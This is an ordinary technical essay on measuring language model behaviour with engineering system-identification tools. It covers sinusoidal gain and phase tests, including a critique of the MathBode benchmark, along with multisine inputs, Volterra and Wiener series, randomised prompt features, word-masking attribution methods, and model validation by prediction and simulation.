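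A deterministic model makes the same mistake each time a problem appears. The coefficient 4.1 appears $k$ times in a series of $k$ cycles with a start phase of 0, so a mistake on it shifts the sine coefficient by $kE/32$. The table shows results for a model that solves every equation exactly except $4.1x+3=27$, where it adds 3 instead of subtracting it and answers 7.32 instead of 5.85. The last column is for the model that rounds to one decimal place, and its phase is 0 throughout.

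| Cycles | Times 4.1 appears | Gain with one mistake | Phase with one mistake | Gain with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 | 0° | 0.94 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.22 | 180° | 0.92 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.44 | 180° | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 3.88 | 180° | 1.00 |

The model with one mistake and the rounding model are both fixed functions of the coefficient, so neither responds slowly to changes in it. From 1 to 4 cycles, the model with one mistake still looks like a low-pass filter with a growing phase error, because the equation it gets wrong makes up a larger share of the prompts as the frequency rises. At 8 and 16 cycles, the mistake dominates the fit. In the rounding model, by contrast, the gain mostly rises with frequency.

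These examples show that a falling gain is not enough to establish low-pass behaviour, especially since each family has only three choices of constants and one awkward problem can affect many series. They do not show which mistakes Wang's models made. Listing the wrong answers by coefficient would show whether a few repeated problems caused the fall.

The compound-interest family is especially prone to this problem. In its first prompt, the model has to find "the compound interest" on \$100 at 8 per cent for six years, and the reference answer is \$158.69, which is the final balance. The interest is \$58.69, so a model that takes the wording literally is wrong by exactly 100. If it does this every time, the constant $c$ absorbs the error, leaving a gain of about 1 and a phase of 0. But if it does so in only one of the 64 prompts, the fitted wave can shift by $100/32$, or 3.1. The exact wave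 at the smallest amplitude also has a height of 3.1, so one change of interpretation can almost erase the gain or double it. This ambiguity could explain some of the large residuals in the family, although errors in raising numbers to the sixth power are another obvious possible cause.

### What the gain still measures

Wang uses the sinusoid as a descriptive tool, without assuming that the model is linear. The paper warns against claiming linearity from a single-sinusoid fit, and recommends richer inputs where the second harmonic or the residuals are large. An experimenter can still use the fit on a language model, even though it is not an amplifier, because a sinusoid can be fitted to any series of numbers, and the fitted amplitude describes those numbers regardless of what produced them.

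It does not justify the word "lag", which concerns time rather than linearity. The paper also suggests using chirps and inputs with several frequencies to separate memory effects from static nonlinearity. When every prompt gets a fresh context, there are no memory effects between prompts, so a chirp again only changes which problems are posed and in what order.

The gain itself is still useful. A model that answered 6.0 to every version of $px+3=27$ at the smallest amplitude would never be wrong by more than 2.5 per cent, so a test that accepts answers within 5 per cent would give it full marks. Its gain would be zero, because its answers do not change with the coefficient. Conversely, the model that always reports the interest instead of the balance would score zero for accuracy on the compound-interest problems, even though its answers change correctly with the rate.

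Gain therefore supplements accuracy by measuring whether the answer changes by the right amount when the problem changes. The slowest series give the most reliable gain because they contain the most problems. A plot of answer against coefficient would show the same behaviour more directly, and would also show where the model fails. For example, if the rounding model rounded to whole numbers, its plot would be flat at the smallest amplitude and have steps at the largest. This is a good reason to keep the three amplitudes.

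Sinusoids also occur inside language models, but there "frequency" has a different meaning. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports on decoders trained to recover input numbers from the internal activity of six models in three families. In every model, decoders that assumed a sinusoidal code worked about as well as the alternatives or better at nearly all layers. Such a code represents a number by the heights of several waves at the position given by its value. The frequencies of these waves determine how quickly the code changes between, say, 4 and 5. They are unrelated to how many prompts MathBode takes to move from 3.9 to 4.1, since a slow series and a fast one cover the same range of values.

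Real dynamics can still occur within a single reply. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures how unstable a model's behaviour becomes as it reasons and uses this to predict wrong answers. The tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. When a wrong answer and a right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher instability score 57 to 78 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the signal is weak to moderate. Some instability accompanied self-correction and higher accuracy. MathBode cannot detect any of this because it records only one final number per prompt.

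### Shuffled prompts and a single conversation

The simplest control is to send the same 64 prompts in random order, put the answers back in their original order, and repeat the fit. If the apparent lag remains after shuffling, it cannot come from the previous prompt, because a different prompt now comes before each one. If it disappears, something in the setup carried information between prompts or changed during the test.

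MathBode's prompts also allow a check without any new queries. The two-cycle series consists of every second prompt of the one-cycle series, run through twice, and the faster series follow the same pattern. An experimenter can therefore assemble the other four series from the one-cycle answers. For one equation at one amplitude, the 960 sinusoidal prompts contain only 97 different problems, apart from possible rounding in the last digit. If the assembled 16-cycle series reproduces the measured gain and phase, the model's behaviour at that frequency was already present at 1 cycle.

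To look for a real lag, the experimenter can run the series in one conversation. A model might then stay too close to its last answer. Suppose it moves only halfway from that answer to the correct one each time,

$$y_t=\tfrac12\,y_{t-1}+\tfrac12\,x_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the exact answer. This is a genuine low-pass filter, and its frequency response is easy to calculate.

| Cycles | Gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|
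| 1 | 0.99 | 6° |
| 2 | 0.96 | 11° |
| 4 | 0.88 | 20° |
| 8 | 0.68 | 29° |
| 16 | 0.45 | 27° |

Once the first few answers have settled, the lag has the same sign and size for all three start phases, including 0. This distinguishes it from the false phases of the memoryless model. Shuffling would also have an effect here, because each answer would be pulled towards a different predecessor.

A smooth wave is not ideal for this experiment because the model can detect the pattern. After two or three cycles it might predict the next answer from the previous ones without doing the calculation, which could remove the lag or even turn it into a lead. The experimenter should therefore run a second conversation with the problems in random order and test whether each error depends on the previous coefficient. Replacing the model's replies in the transcript with the exact answers would keep its mistakes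 from affecting later answers.

### Exact calculation by newer models

The models tested in MathBode date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones calculate much more reliably. The closest counterpart from 2026 is PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), which compares models' answers for 18 tax and benefit outputs across 100 American households with a calculator's results. In the snapshot of 30 September, GPT-6 Sol matched the calculator exactly in 95.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 93.7 per cent. These calculations involve more rules than a linear equation. A model that solved all of MathBode's problems correctly would have a gain of 1 and a phase of 0 at every frequency, so the test could not distinguish it from other such models.

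Unlike MathBode, PolicyBench scores exact matches and does not vary one number in a controlled way. An experimenter could combine the two designs by raising one household's income in small steps and comparing the model's tax figure with the calculator's at each step. Tax and benefit rules often have thresholds where the correct answer changes slope or jumps, so a model that smoothed over a threshold would be wrong there even if its gain over the whole range was close to 1.

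The test conditions would need as much care as the problems. PolicyEngine found that requiring answers through a particular software tool had switched off extended thinking in three Claude models. MathBode's limit of 1,028 tokens could have a similar effect on a model that writes out a long division, because the reply may end before the final number. Sixteen-digit coefficients would make this more likely, and with a start phase of 0 they are most common at the lowest frequency.

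## Random and multi-frequency inputs

A sinusoidal test at one frequency gives the experimenter two numbers, a gain and a phase. A constant input gives only one, the level at which the output settles. Neither test can determine a linear system whose output depends on its last ten inputs, because that system has ten coefficients. Random inputs and sums of many sinusoids contain many frequencies, so the experimenter can measure many coefficients in one experiment.

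### Persistent excitation

In the earlier example $y(t)=a_1u(t-1)+a_2u(t-2)$, a constant input of 1 gives a settled output of 0.9. The true coefficients are 0.6 and 0.3, but 0.9 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.7, would give the same output. To find out how many coefficients an input can determine, the experimenter arranges its lagged values in a matrix with one row for each output reading. For a system that depends on its last $n$ inputs, the matrix is

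$$U=\begin{pmatrix}u(n)&u(n-1)&\cdots&u(1)\\u(n+1)&u(n)&\cdots&u(2)\\\vdots&\vdots&&\vdots\\u(N)&u(N-1)&\cdots&u(N-n+1)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without noise, the output readings equal $Uh$, where $h$ is the column of coefficients. The rank of $U$ is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. An input is persistently exciting of order $n$ if this rank is $n$. If the rank is lower, some nonzero column $v$ satisfies $Uv=0$. The coefficients $h$ and $h+v$ then produce identical readings, so no fitting method can distinguish them.

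For a constant input, all the columns are the same and the rank is 1. Every delayed copy of a sinusoid is a mixture of $\cos\omega t$ and $\sin\omega t$, so the rank is 2. Each further frequency adds 2, so five sinusoids are enough for ten coefficients. White noise, a series of independent random values, has full rank once there are enough rows. A step also has full rank if the recording includes the jump, but the jump happens only once. Each later row contains a single repeated value, so a longer recording improves the estimate of the final level but hardly improves the estimates of the individual coefficients.

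When readings are noisy, an input can have full rank and still give imprecise estimates of the coefficients. For example, an input that wobbles slightly around a constant has full rank, but only the wobble provides information about the separate coefficients. The standard errors of those coefficients are inversely proportional to the size of the wobble and to the square root of the number of readings, so a wobble a hundred times smaller requires 10,000 times as many readings for the same precision.

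A nonlinear system needs an even more varied input, because the matrix must also have a column for each nonlinear term. Random switching between +1 and −1 gives a full-rank matrix for a linear system, but at these two values $u^2$ is always 1 and $u^3$ always equals $u$. The output of a squaring device is therefore the same as that of a constant source of 1, and the output of a cubing device is the same as that of a device that passes its input through unchanged.

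### Varied and nearly constant inputs compared

*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) proposes studying people in this way. The person is the system, a programmable environment such as virtual reality supplies the inputs, and the outputs are actions, eye movements or heart rate. The demonstration uses no human data, only a simulated linear system with Gaussian noise and known parameters. One model is fitted to the system's responses to varied inputs and another to its responses to nearly constant inputs. Both models then predict the responses to new inputs.

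Cipresso compares the real and predicted outputs by their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.35 for the model fitted to varied inputs and 1.62 for the model fitted to nearly constant ones. The algebra above already implies that varied inputs would give the smaller distance, so the simulation illustrates the theory and does not test it. The ratio of 4.6 depends on the system, the noise and how nearly constant the inputs were. A person or a language model would be a harder case, since neither is linear.

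Cipresso also suggests a measure of how informative a set of inputs is. For each pair of candidate models, the experimenter finds the input in the set that separates their outputs most. The measure is the smallest of these separations across all pairs. This definition fails for models with continuously adjustable parameters, because two models with almost equal parameters give almost equal outputs for any input of limited size, so the measure is always zero.

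The idea does work for a finite list of candidates. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) analyse this case for linear systems in *High Effort, Low Gain*. The input only has to separate the true system from each of the others on the list, so it need not excite everything. In one of their examples, two candidates differ in a single number that only one input affects, and $d$ further inputs act on parts of the system that are already known. Random noise spreads its power equally over all the inputs, so only $1/(d+1)$ of it is useful, whereas a designed input can put all its power where the candidates differ. Without the further inputs, random noise does as well as the best design, so designing an input is worth the effort only if the experimenter already knows which parts of the system are in doubt.

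### Building a random-phase multisine

A multisine combines the variety of random noise with the precision of a sweep. Schoukens and colleagues recommend building it as follows.

1. Choose a period of $N$ inputs, after which the signal repeats. The available frequencies are 1, 2, 3 and so on, in cycles per period.
2. Choose the frequencies to excite and give each an amplitude $A_k$. The others get an amplitude of zero.
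3. Draw a random phase $\varphi_k$ between 0 and 360 degrees for each excited frequency.
4. Add up the waves,
$$u(t)=\sum_k A_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kt}{N}+\varphi_k\right).$$
5. Send several periods without a break. Discard the first, in which the output is still settling, and calculate the size and phase of every output frequency in each of the others.
6. Draw new phases and repeat.

With more than about ten frequencies, the values of $u(t)$ follow a nearly Gaussian distribution, so the signal looks like noise. Unlike a multisine, however, any one recording of real noise has by chance far less power than average at some frequencies, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more, and measurements at those frequencies are poor. Averaging removes these dips slowly, and an experimenter needs at least 64 recordings to be 95 per cent sure that the loss of power at a frequency is no more than about a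 fifth.

### Odd frequencies and the gaps between them

The input in step 2 usually contains only odd frequencies, with some left out. Noël, Esfahani and colleagues (2016), in *A nonlinear state-space approach to hysteresis identification*, give the example of a signal that contains frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 11 but omits 5 and 9. A linear time-invariant system responds only at the frequencies in the input. Squaring the signal combines its frequencies in pairs, and the sum or difference of two odd numbers is even. Cubing combines them in threes, which gives odd numbers, including the omitted $5=1+1+3$ and $9=11-3+1$. Likewise, all even powers produce even frequencies and all odd powers produce odd ones.

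| Output frequency | What appears there besides noise |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 11 | Linear response and odd nonlinearity |
| 5, 9 and odd frequencies above 11 | Odd nonlinearity only |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on | Even nonlinearity only |

The omitted frequencies are called detection lines. The experimenter measures the noise by comparing successive periods, because noise changes from one period to the next while the distortion repeats exactly. One experiment gives the frequency response, both kinds of distortion and the noise level.

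A single draw of phases can miss a distortion. Suppose that the input contains only frequencies 1 and 3, each with a height of 1, and the device cubes it. Two combinations, $1+1+3$ and $3+3-1$, contribute to the output at frequency 5. Its height is

$$\tfrac34\left|\,1+e^{i(\varphi_3-3\varphi_1)}\right|,$$

which can be anything from 0 to 1.5, depending on the phases. In the worst case the two contributions cancel and the device looks free of odd distortion, so step 6 is essential. If the experimenter knows nothing about the system in advance, Schoukens and colleagues advise measuring two periods for each draw and using the remaining time for as many draws as possible.

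Whether distortion is even or odd also depends on the baseline. A device that cubes its input produces only odd distortion when tested around zero. Around a baseline of 1, its output is $(1+v)^3=1+3v+3v^2+v^3$, and the $3v^2$ term appears at the even frequencies. Most numbers in prompts vary around a baseline other than zero.

In the electronic circuit that imitates a stiffening spring, Schoukens and colleagues left out one in five odd frequencies from the input. For a weak input, the distortion was about 3 per cent of the output amplitude at the excited frequencies, small enough for a linear model of moderate accuracy. For the strongest input, it was as large as the output at those frequencies. In the air system of a diesel engine, the distortion was about a tenth of the linear response, so a designer could keep a linear model and allow for errors of 10 per cent. Noël and colleagues simulated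 a vibrating part with hysteresis like that caused by friction in joints, and found strong odd distortion but no even distortion. They could therefore drop all the even terms before fitting a nonlinear model.

Leaving frequencies out can also make the linear measurement more precise. Schoukens and colleagues tested a hair dryer whose distortion was mostly even, measuring for the same total time with each type of signal. An odd multisine reduced the standard deviation of the frequency response almost tenfold compared with random noise, because the even distortion no longer fell on the measured frequencies. With noise, they would have needed to measure for about 100 times as long to reach this precision.

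Multisines suit networks that receive a numerical signal, such as a recurrent network that processes sensor readings. In a conversation with a language model, a multisine with frequencies up to 11 cycles per period needs more than 22 turns per period, so three periods take about 70 turns. By the second period, the model's context contains the first, so the periods are not true repeats. Repeating the sequence in a fresh conversation would measure the random variation, but the output might never become periodic, as the method requires. When every prompt gets a fresh context, a plot of answers against input values is enough.

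### The best linear approximation

Sometimes a linear model is useful even though the system is not linear. The natural choice is the best linear approximation, the linear model with the least mean squared error for a stated class of inputs. At a given frequency, let $U$ and $Y$ be the complex numbers that hold the size and phase of the input and output in one recording. The best gain $G$ minimises the average of $|Y-GU|^2$ over many recordings, which gives

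$$G(\omega)=\frac{\overline{Y\,U^{*}}}{\overline{|U|^2}}=\frac{S_{yu}(\omega)}{S_{uu}(\omega)} .$$

The bar denotes an average, and $U^{*}$ is $U$ with the sign of its phase reversed. The numerator $S_{yu}$ is the cross-spectrum. An output that keeps a fixed size and phase relative to the input adds up in this average, while an output with an unrelated phase cancels out. The denominator $S_{uu}$ is the input spectrum, which is the input's power at that frequency. For a linear time-invariant system, $G$ is the ordinary frequency response.

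Consider the cubing device $y=u^3$ with a Gaussian input of mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The device has no memory, so $G$ is the same at every frequency and equals the slope of the best straight line through the data. For a Gaussian variable, the average of $u^2$ is $s^2$ and the average of $u^4$ is $3s^4$. Therefore

$$G=\frac{E[yu]}{E[u^2]}=\frac{E[u^4]}{E[u^2]}=\frac{3s^4}{s^2}=3s^2 .$$

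The measured gain is 3 for $s=1$ and 12 for $s=2$, so doubling the input quadruples the gain. Averaging over more recordings makes each estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the difference between them. For the squaring device, the best linear approximation is zero because $E[u^3]=0$. It was also zero in the sinusoidal sweep.

The gain also depends on how the input values are distributed. All the inputs in the next table have the same standard deviation and go through the same cubing device.

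| Input with standard deviation $s$ | Best linear gain |
|---|---|
| Random switching between $+s$ and $-s$ | $s^2$ |
| Sinusoid | $1.5\,s^2$ |
| Uniform distribution | $1.8\,s^2$ |
| Gaussian distribution | $3\,s^2$ |

The value for the sinusoid is the describing function from earlier, since $\tfrac34A^2=1.5s^2$ when $A=\sqrt2\,s$. Gaussian inputs give the largest gain because they occasionally take extreme values, which cubing amplifies the most.

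This problem can arise even when the fit is good. With a Gaussian input, the straight line explains 60 per cent of the variance of the cubing device's output, whatever the value of $s$. The other 40 per cent looks like noise, although the device has none. Someone testing a language model might attribute a similar remainder to the random choice of words. They can check by sending the same inputs again, because a remainder caused by nonlinearity will be the same each time.

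The usual error bars are also wrong, because standard linear theory assumes that the remainder is independent of the input, but here the two are only uncorrelated. Schoukens and colleagues show that for $y=u^n$ the true variance of the estimated gain is $2n+1$ times the theoretical value. For the cubing device, the theoretical standard error is therefore too small by a factor of 2.6.

A poor choice of input can make a memoryless device appear to have memory. Schoukens and colleagues smoothed uniform noise by adding half of each value to the next. When they fed the result to the cubing device, the device's gain varied with frequency. When they used Gaussian noise smoothed in the same way, the gain was constant, as it should be. An experimenter who varies a number in a series of unrelated prompts should therefore draw each value independently or use a Gaussian distribution.

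Engineers accept these limits because the approximation takes little work and is often good enough. *Electrochemical impedance spectroscopy beyond linearity and stationarity* (Hallemans, Howey and colleagues, 2023) reviews its use on lithium-ion batteries, where current is the input and voltage the output. The relation is nonlinear, but as a common rule of thumb, engineers treat it as linear if the voltage changes by no more than 15 millivolts. With larger currents, the distortion at the detection lines indicates whether the linear model is still adequate.

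### Volterra series

To describe the nonlinearity itself, engineers extend the convolution formula with products of past inputs. The result is a Volterra series, named after the mathematician Vito Volterra. For a system that depends on its last $n$ inputs,

$$y(t)=h_0+\sum_{i}h_1(i)\,u(t-i)+\sum_{i\le j}h_2(i,j)\,u(t-i)\,u(t-j)+\sum_{i\le j\le k}h_3(i,j,k)\,u(t-i)\,u(t-j)\,u(t-k)+\dots$$

where all the lags run from 0 to $n-1$. The first sum is the ordinary impulse response. In the second, $h_2(0,1)$ states how much the output changes because of the combination of the current input and the previous one, beyond what each does separately. The squaring device has just one coefficient, $h_2(0,0)=1$, and the cubing device also has one, $h_3(0,0,0)=1$.

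A Volterra series with enough terms can approximate a system as closely as desired if the system has fading memory and its inputs stay within fixed limits. Fading memory means that two input histories give nearly the same output now if they have been nearly the same recently, however much they differed long ago. The recurrent unit with two settled states lacks fading memory, because an input from the distant past can determine which state it is in now.

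Language models fit the condition badly. If the first line of a long conversation is a request for answers in French, the model may still follow it after 10,000 words of English. The influence of an early word depends on its meaning as well as its age. The theorem still formally holds if the context has a maximum length, because text beyond that limit has no effect, but $n$ then has to be the length of the whole context.

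### Wiener's white-noise method

The mathematician Norbert Wiener rearranged the series to make its terms easier to measure with Gaussian white noise. For this input, the terms of Wiener's version are uncorrelated, so the experimenter can estimate each one without knowing the others. For the cubing device, the rearrangement is

$$u^3=3s^2u+\bigl(u^3-3s^2u\bigr).$$

The first part is the best linear approximation, and the second is uncorrelated with $u$. Wiener's first-order coefficient is therefore $3s^2$, which changes with the strength of the noise, while Volterra's is zero.

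To estimate a coefficient, the experimenter multiplies the output by the relevant past inputs and averages the product. For example, if a system multiplies its last two inputs, so that $y(t)=u(t)u(t-1)$, the average of $y(t)u(t)u(t-1)$ is $s^4$, and dividing by $s^4$ gives the correct coefficient of 1. For any other pair of different lags, the average is zero.

Miller, Vildavski and Norcia (2008), in *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System*, study the brain's electrical responses to images. They spread their inputs over the whole operating range, as Wiener did, but keep Volterra's form because it is easier to interpret. They warn that experiment time rises steeply with memory length and interaction order, which often forces researchers to simplify the model.

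### Counting the coefficients

With $n$ lagged inputs, the series up to third order has

$$\binom{n+3}{3}=\frac{(n+3)(n+2)(n+1)}{6}$$

coefficients, including the constant.

| Lagged inputs | Constant and first order | Second order | Third order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 55 | 220 | 286 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,050 | 171,700 | 176,851 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,500 | 167,167,000 | 167,668,501 |

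A 1,000-word prompt, with each word described by a single number, thus needs about 168 million coefficients. Without further assumptions, the experimenter needs at least that many replies, which would take more than five years at one per second. Real text needs even more coefficients, because a single number can record whether a word is present but not which of many thousands of words it is, and the effect of an instruction with several conditions may depend on more than three words at once.

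Wiener's averages do not avoid the problem. Suppose the system is $y(t)=u(t)u(t-1)$, but the experimenter knows only that the output might depend on any pair of the last 1,000 inputs. After 10,000 readings, the estimate for a typical pair has a standard error of 0.01, compared with a true coefficient of 1 for the pair that matters. There are about 500,000 pairs, so if the experimenter uses all the estimates to predict the output, their errors add up to a variance 50 times that of the real output.

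For a long prompt, the experimenter therefore has to reduce the number of inputs or assume that most coefficients are close to zero. Researchers have done both with language models.

### Randomised prompt features

An experimenter can make random choices about the text of a prompt, although text has no direct equivalent of a random waveform. In a factorial design, they pick a few features of the prompt, write two versions of each, and test every combination. Four features give 16 prompts and ten give 1,024. With more features, they can test a random selection of the combinations.

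If $z_i$ is $+1$ for one version of feature $i$ and $-1$ for the other, the readout is

$$y=b_0+\sum_i b_i z_i+\sum_{i<j}b_{ij}\,z_iz_j+\dots$$

This is a Volterra series with features in place of lags. It has no squared terms because $z_i^2$ is always 1. When all combinations are equally common, the products are uncorrelated, so each coefficient is the average of $y$ times the corresponding product, as in Wiener's method.

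The rank condition applies here too. If every long prompt also gives the model an expert role and no short prompt does, the columns for length and role are identical, so the data cannot separate their effects. Choosing each feature independently at random prevents this in a large enough experiment.

*Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) applies a four-feature design to DeepSeek's deepseek-v4pro model. The features include whether the prompt is long or short and how precisely it describes the model's role. The readout is the proof's score minus the number of tokens divided by 1,000, and the study treats 0.5 as the smallest effect of practical importance. An extra 500 tokens therefore cancel a half-point improvement in the proof score. Because a feature with no effect on the readout may have changed both quality and length, a report should give the two separately.

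Experimenters can also randomize features within a running conversation. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025), language model agents take on the personas of survey respondents. Each agent makes 14 choices, each among three products drawn at random from all possible ones. Its earlier choices stay in the context, so the random input goes to a system with a state. If each agent gets its own draw, the earlier products are unrelated to the current ones, and their influence averages out when the researchers estimate the effect of a product feature. An analyst could also use the same data to test for memory, by adding columns for the products in the previous task and checking whether they help to predict the current choice.

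### Randomly masked words

A second approach starts from a fixed text and hides random parts of it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model gives the sentence a score of +4 for positive feeling when "never" and "fails" are both present or both hidden, and −4 when only one is present. With $z=+1$ for a visible word and $-1$ for a hidden one, the score is $4z_1z_2$. The score depends entirely on the interaction between the two words, so on average neither has an effect of its own, and a method that gives each word a separate weight would detect no effect.

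For models that write text, Kang and colleagues hide parts of the input and use the probability of the model's original answer as the readout. This is possible only if the service reveals probabilities or lets the experimenter score a given answer. Kang and colleagues then fit a series of the kind above and judge it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the readout that it explains for new random masks.

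The main difficulty is again the number of possible interactions, since 100 words can form about 79 million combinations of up to five. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few of these matter. They choose the masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions, so that they can identify the important combinations from the pattern of responses. The method handles inputs of about 1,000 words and explained the responses up to 20 per cent better than methods with a separate weight for each word. But it needs around 20,000 queries for an input of 100 words.

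*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs about tenfold. The method hides each word at random with probability one half, records the readout, and fits a large set of small decision trees to the results. It then extracts the coefficients of the series from the trees and keeps the largest. Across four datasets, the fit was 15 to 25 per cent better than with a separate weight for each word. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees, although a 512-word review has more than 22 million possible coefficients up to third order.

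The number of queries is still large. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for a text with $n$ parts, or about 9,000 to 37,000 for a 512-word review. Hiding whole sentences takes fewer queries, between 768 and 3,072 for an article with 64 sentences, but the result no longer shows which words in a sentence matter.

The saving depends on the assumption that large interactions build on smaller ones. If a combination of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. Butler and colleagues checked this and found that more than 80 per cent of the expected smaller combinations were also among the important ones. However, they checked it on a small text classifier and a model that matches images with captions, neither of which writes text. The support for text generation is indirect. The method worked better than separate weights on two question-answering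 datasets, with Llama models of 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. An instruction that takes effect only when three particular words occur together would break the assumption for a method that gives presence the value 1 and absence 0. With values of $+1$ and $-1$ and random masks, the same instruction also produces effects for the single words and pairs, which the trees can find.

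Comparing the two methods does not show whether designed masks are better than random ones, because the methods also analyse the responses differently. In both methods, as in the best linear approximation, the coefficients depend on the inputs. A film review with half its words missing is barely readable, and the model may treat it differently from a review with one word changed. A high $R^2$ does not rule this out, because the test masks are drawn in the same way as the ones used for fitting. Hiding only a few words at a time is better for studying small edits, and will probably give different coefficients. Each fit also applies to a single text, so another review needs several thousand queries of its own.

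## Fitting a model of the behaviour and checking it on new inputs

Measured gains and coefficients describe tests that an experimenter has already run. To predict the response to an untried input, the experimenter needs a model, and needs to check it on inputs that played no part in the fit. Suppose that at each turn $t$ of a conversation, a user asks a chatbot for a reply of $u(t)$ words and gets one of $y(t)$ words. A simple candidate model is

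$$y(t)=a\,y(t-1)+b\,u(t),$$

where $a$ is the influence of the previous reply's length and $b$ is the influence of the request. The experimenter records some conversations, finds the $a$ and $b$ that give the smallest sum of squared errors, and then tests the equation on other conversations.

### Choosing a class of models

This model uses a past output. In a linear system that is convenient but not necessary, because with $a=0.5$ the model is equivalent to a sum of past requests with weights $b$, $0.5b$, $0.25b$ and so on. Schoukens and Ljung explain that a nonlinear model built only from delayed inputs cannot reproduce hysteresis, chaos or a resonance that moves with the input level, because these effects need a nonlinearity inside a feedback loop. An experimenter can look for such a loop by measuring the best linear approximation at several amplitudes or baselines. If its resonances or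 time constants move, the model needs feedback. For example, the time constant of the small recurrent unit in the step tests fell from 8.7 steps to 0.4 when the baseline rose.

General nonlinear models have too many coefficients to estimate in most experiments, so engineers often build models from simple blocks. *Identification of Block-Oriented Nonlinear Systems starting from Linear Approximations* (Schoukens and Tiels, 2016) surveys models that combine linear time-invariant blocks with memoryless curves. In a Hammerstein model, the input goes through the curve first and then the linear block. A Wiener model has the opposite order. With ten lags and a cubic curve, a Hammerstein model has ten coefficients for the block and four for the curve. One of these is redundant, because doubling the curve and halving the block leaves the output unchanged. That leaves 13, compared with 286 for the full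 third-order Volterra series.

Gaussian inputs make these models easier to fit. By Bussgang's theorem, a memoryless curve $g$ changes the cross-spectrum only by a constant factor, the curve's average slope $\alpha=E[g'(u)]$. The best linear approximation of a Hammerstein or Wiener model therefore has the same shape as its linear block, so the experimenter can measure that shape first and fit the curve afterwards. For the cubing device, the slope is $3u^2$ and its average is $3s^2$, the gain found earlier. The method fails for the squaring device, whose average slope is zero.

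### Measuring the error on new data

Extra coefficients never increase a least-squares model's error on the data used for the fit. A polynomial with 20 coefficients can pass exactly through 20 readings of pure noise taken at different inputs. Validation therefore needs fresh records. Schoukens and Ljung give a common measure of how well a model reproduces them,

$$\text{fit}=100\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (y(t)-\hat y(t))^2}{\sum_t (y(t)-\bar y)^2}}\right),$$

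where $\bar y$ is the average output. A model that always gives the average scores 0, and a perfect model scores 100. This scale is stricter than $R^2$, because a fit of 50 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.75.

The remaining errors also show what the model has missed. If they are correlated with past inputs, a more flexible linear part may help. If successive errors are correlated with each other, the model of the noise is incomplete. More data reduces errors due to random noise but does not remove an error that comes from an unsuitable model class.

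### Prediction and simulation

A one-step prediction uses the measured outputs up to the previous moment. A simulation uses only the inputs and a starting state, with the model's own earlier outputs replacing the measured ones. In the chatbot example, a one-step prediction estimates the length of the next reply from the actual length of the last one, while a simulation estimates the length of every reply in the conversation from the list of requests.

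Schoukens and Ljung use a simple example to show why simulation is a harder test than prediction. The system obeys $y(t)=y(t-1)+u(t)+C$, and the model leaves out the constant $C$. Each prediction starts from the measured previous output, so it is wrong only by $C$. The simulation starts each step from its own previous output, so its error grows to $Ct$ after $t$ steps. If $C$ is 2 words per turn, the prediction at turn 50 is wrong by 2 words and the simulation by 100.

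Predictions look particularly good when the output changes slowly. If successive outputs have a correlation of 0.99, a forecast that repeats the last output has an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though it ignores the input.

A laboratory system of two water tanks shows how much larger the error can be in simulation than in one-step prediction. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the model calculates the lower tank's water level every four seconds. A black-box model with 15 past inputs and 15 past outputs had an error of 0.057 per cent in one-step prediction and 4.62 per cent in simulation. A physical model that included flow losses simulated new data with an error of 1.78 per cent, compared with 5.93 per cent without the loss terms. The losses could explain only a small part of that improvement, so the added terms must have compensated for other faults in the model.

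Prediction is enough for a monitor that warns about the next reply in a running conversation. Forecasting how a chatbot will behave in a service that has not launched yet requires simulation, because there are no real replies to correct the forecast.

### The oscillator experiment

Schoukens and colleagues tested a linear model on the electronic circuit that imitates a stiffening spring. They fed the circuit random noise with frequencies up to 200 hertz and divided the constant-amplitude part of the recording into ten records of 8,692 readings each. They fitted a second-order linear model of the circuit, together with a sixth-order model of the noise, to each record.

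At the tested amplitude, the linear model simulated the output reasonably well. Schoukens and Ljung report a 12 per cent error for the best linear approximation of the same circuit. The noise model also correctly predicted the size of the error at each frequency, even though most of the error was nonlinear distortion.

The correlation check showed that the remaining errors were correlated with the input, most strongly with values that the circuit had not yet received. A circuit cannot respond to future inputs, and nothing fed the output back to the signal generator, so this correlation had to come from the nonlinearity.

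Schoukens and colleagues then simulated the response to noise that slowly grew to about twice the amplitude used for the fit. The model did well while the input was small, but the errors became very large once the input exceeded that original amplitude.

The model's stated uncertainty was also too small. Linear theory gives a standard deviation for the estimated gain, calculated from the noise model, but the standard deviation across the ten separate fits was about 4 decibels larger, a factor of 1.6. If the estimates are normally distributed around the right value, a nominal 95 per cent interval then has only about 78 per cent coverage. As with the cubing device's error bars, this happens because nonlinear distortion depends on the input. Using the observed spread corrects the interval at the tested amplitude, but it doesn't reveal the failure at higher amplitudes, because all ten records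 were taken at the same amplitude.

Schoukens and Ljung fitted a nonlinear model with feedback to the circuit, reducing the error on new noise of the same kind to 0.49 per cent. They then simplified the model from 30 nonlinear coefficients to three, which lowered that error to 0.40 per cent and also reduced the error on the growing noise. The simpler model's equations matched the physical structure of the circuit, although a different structure could have produced the same behaviour.

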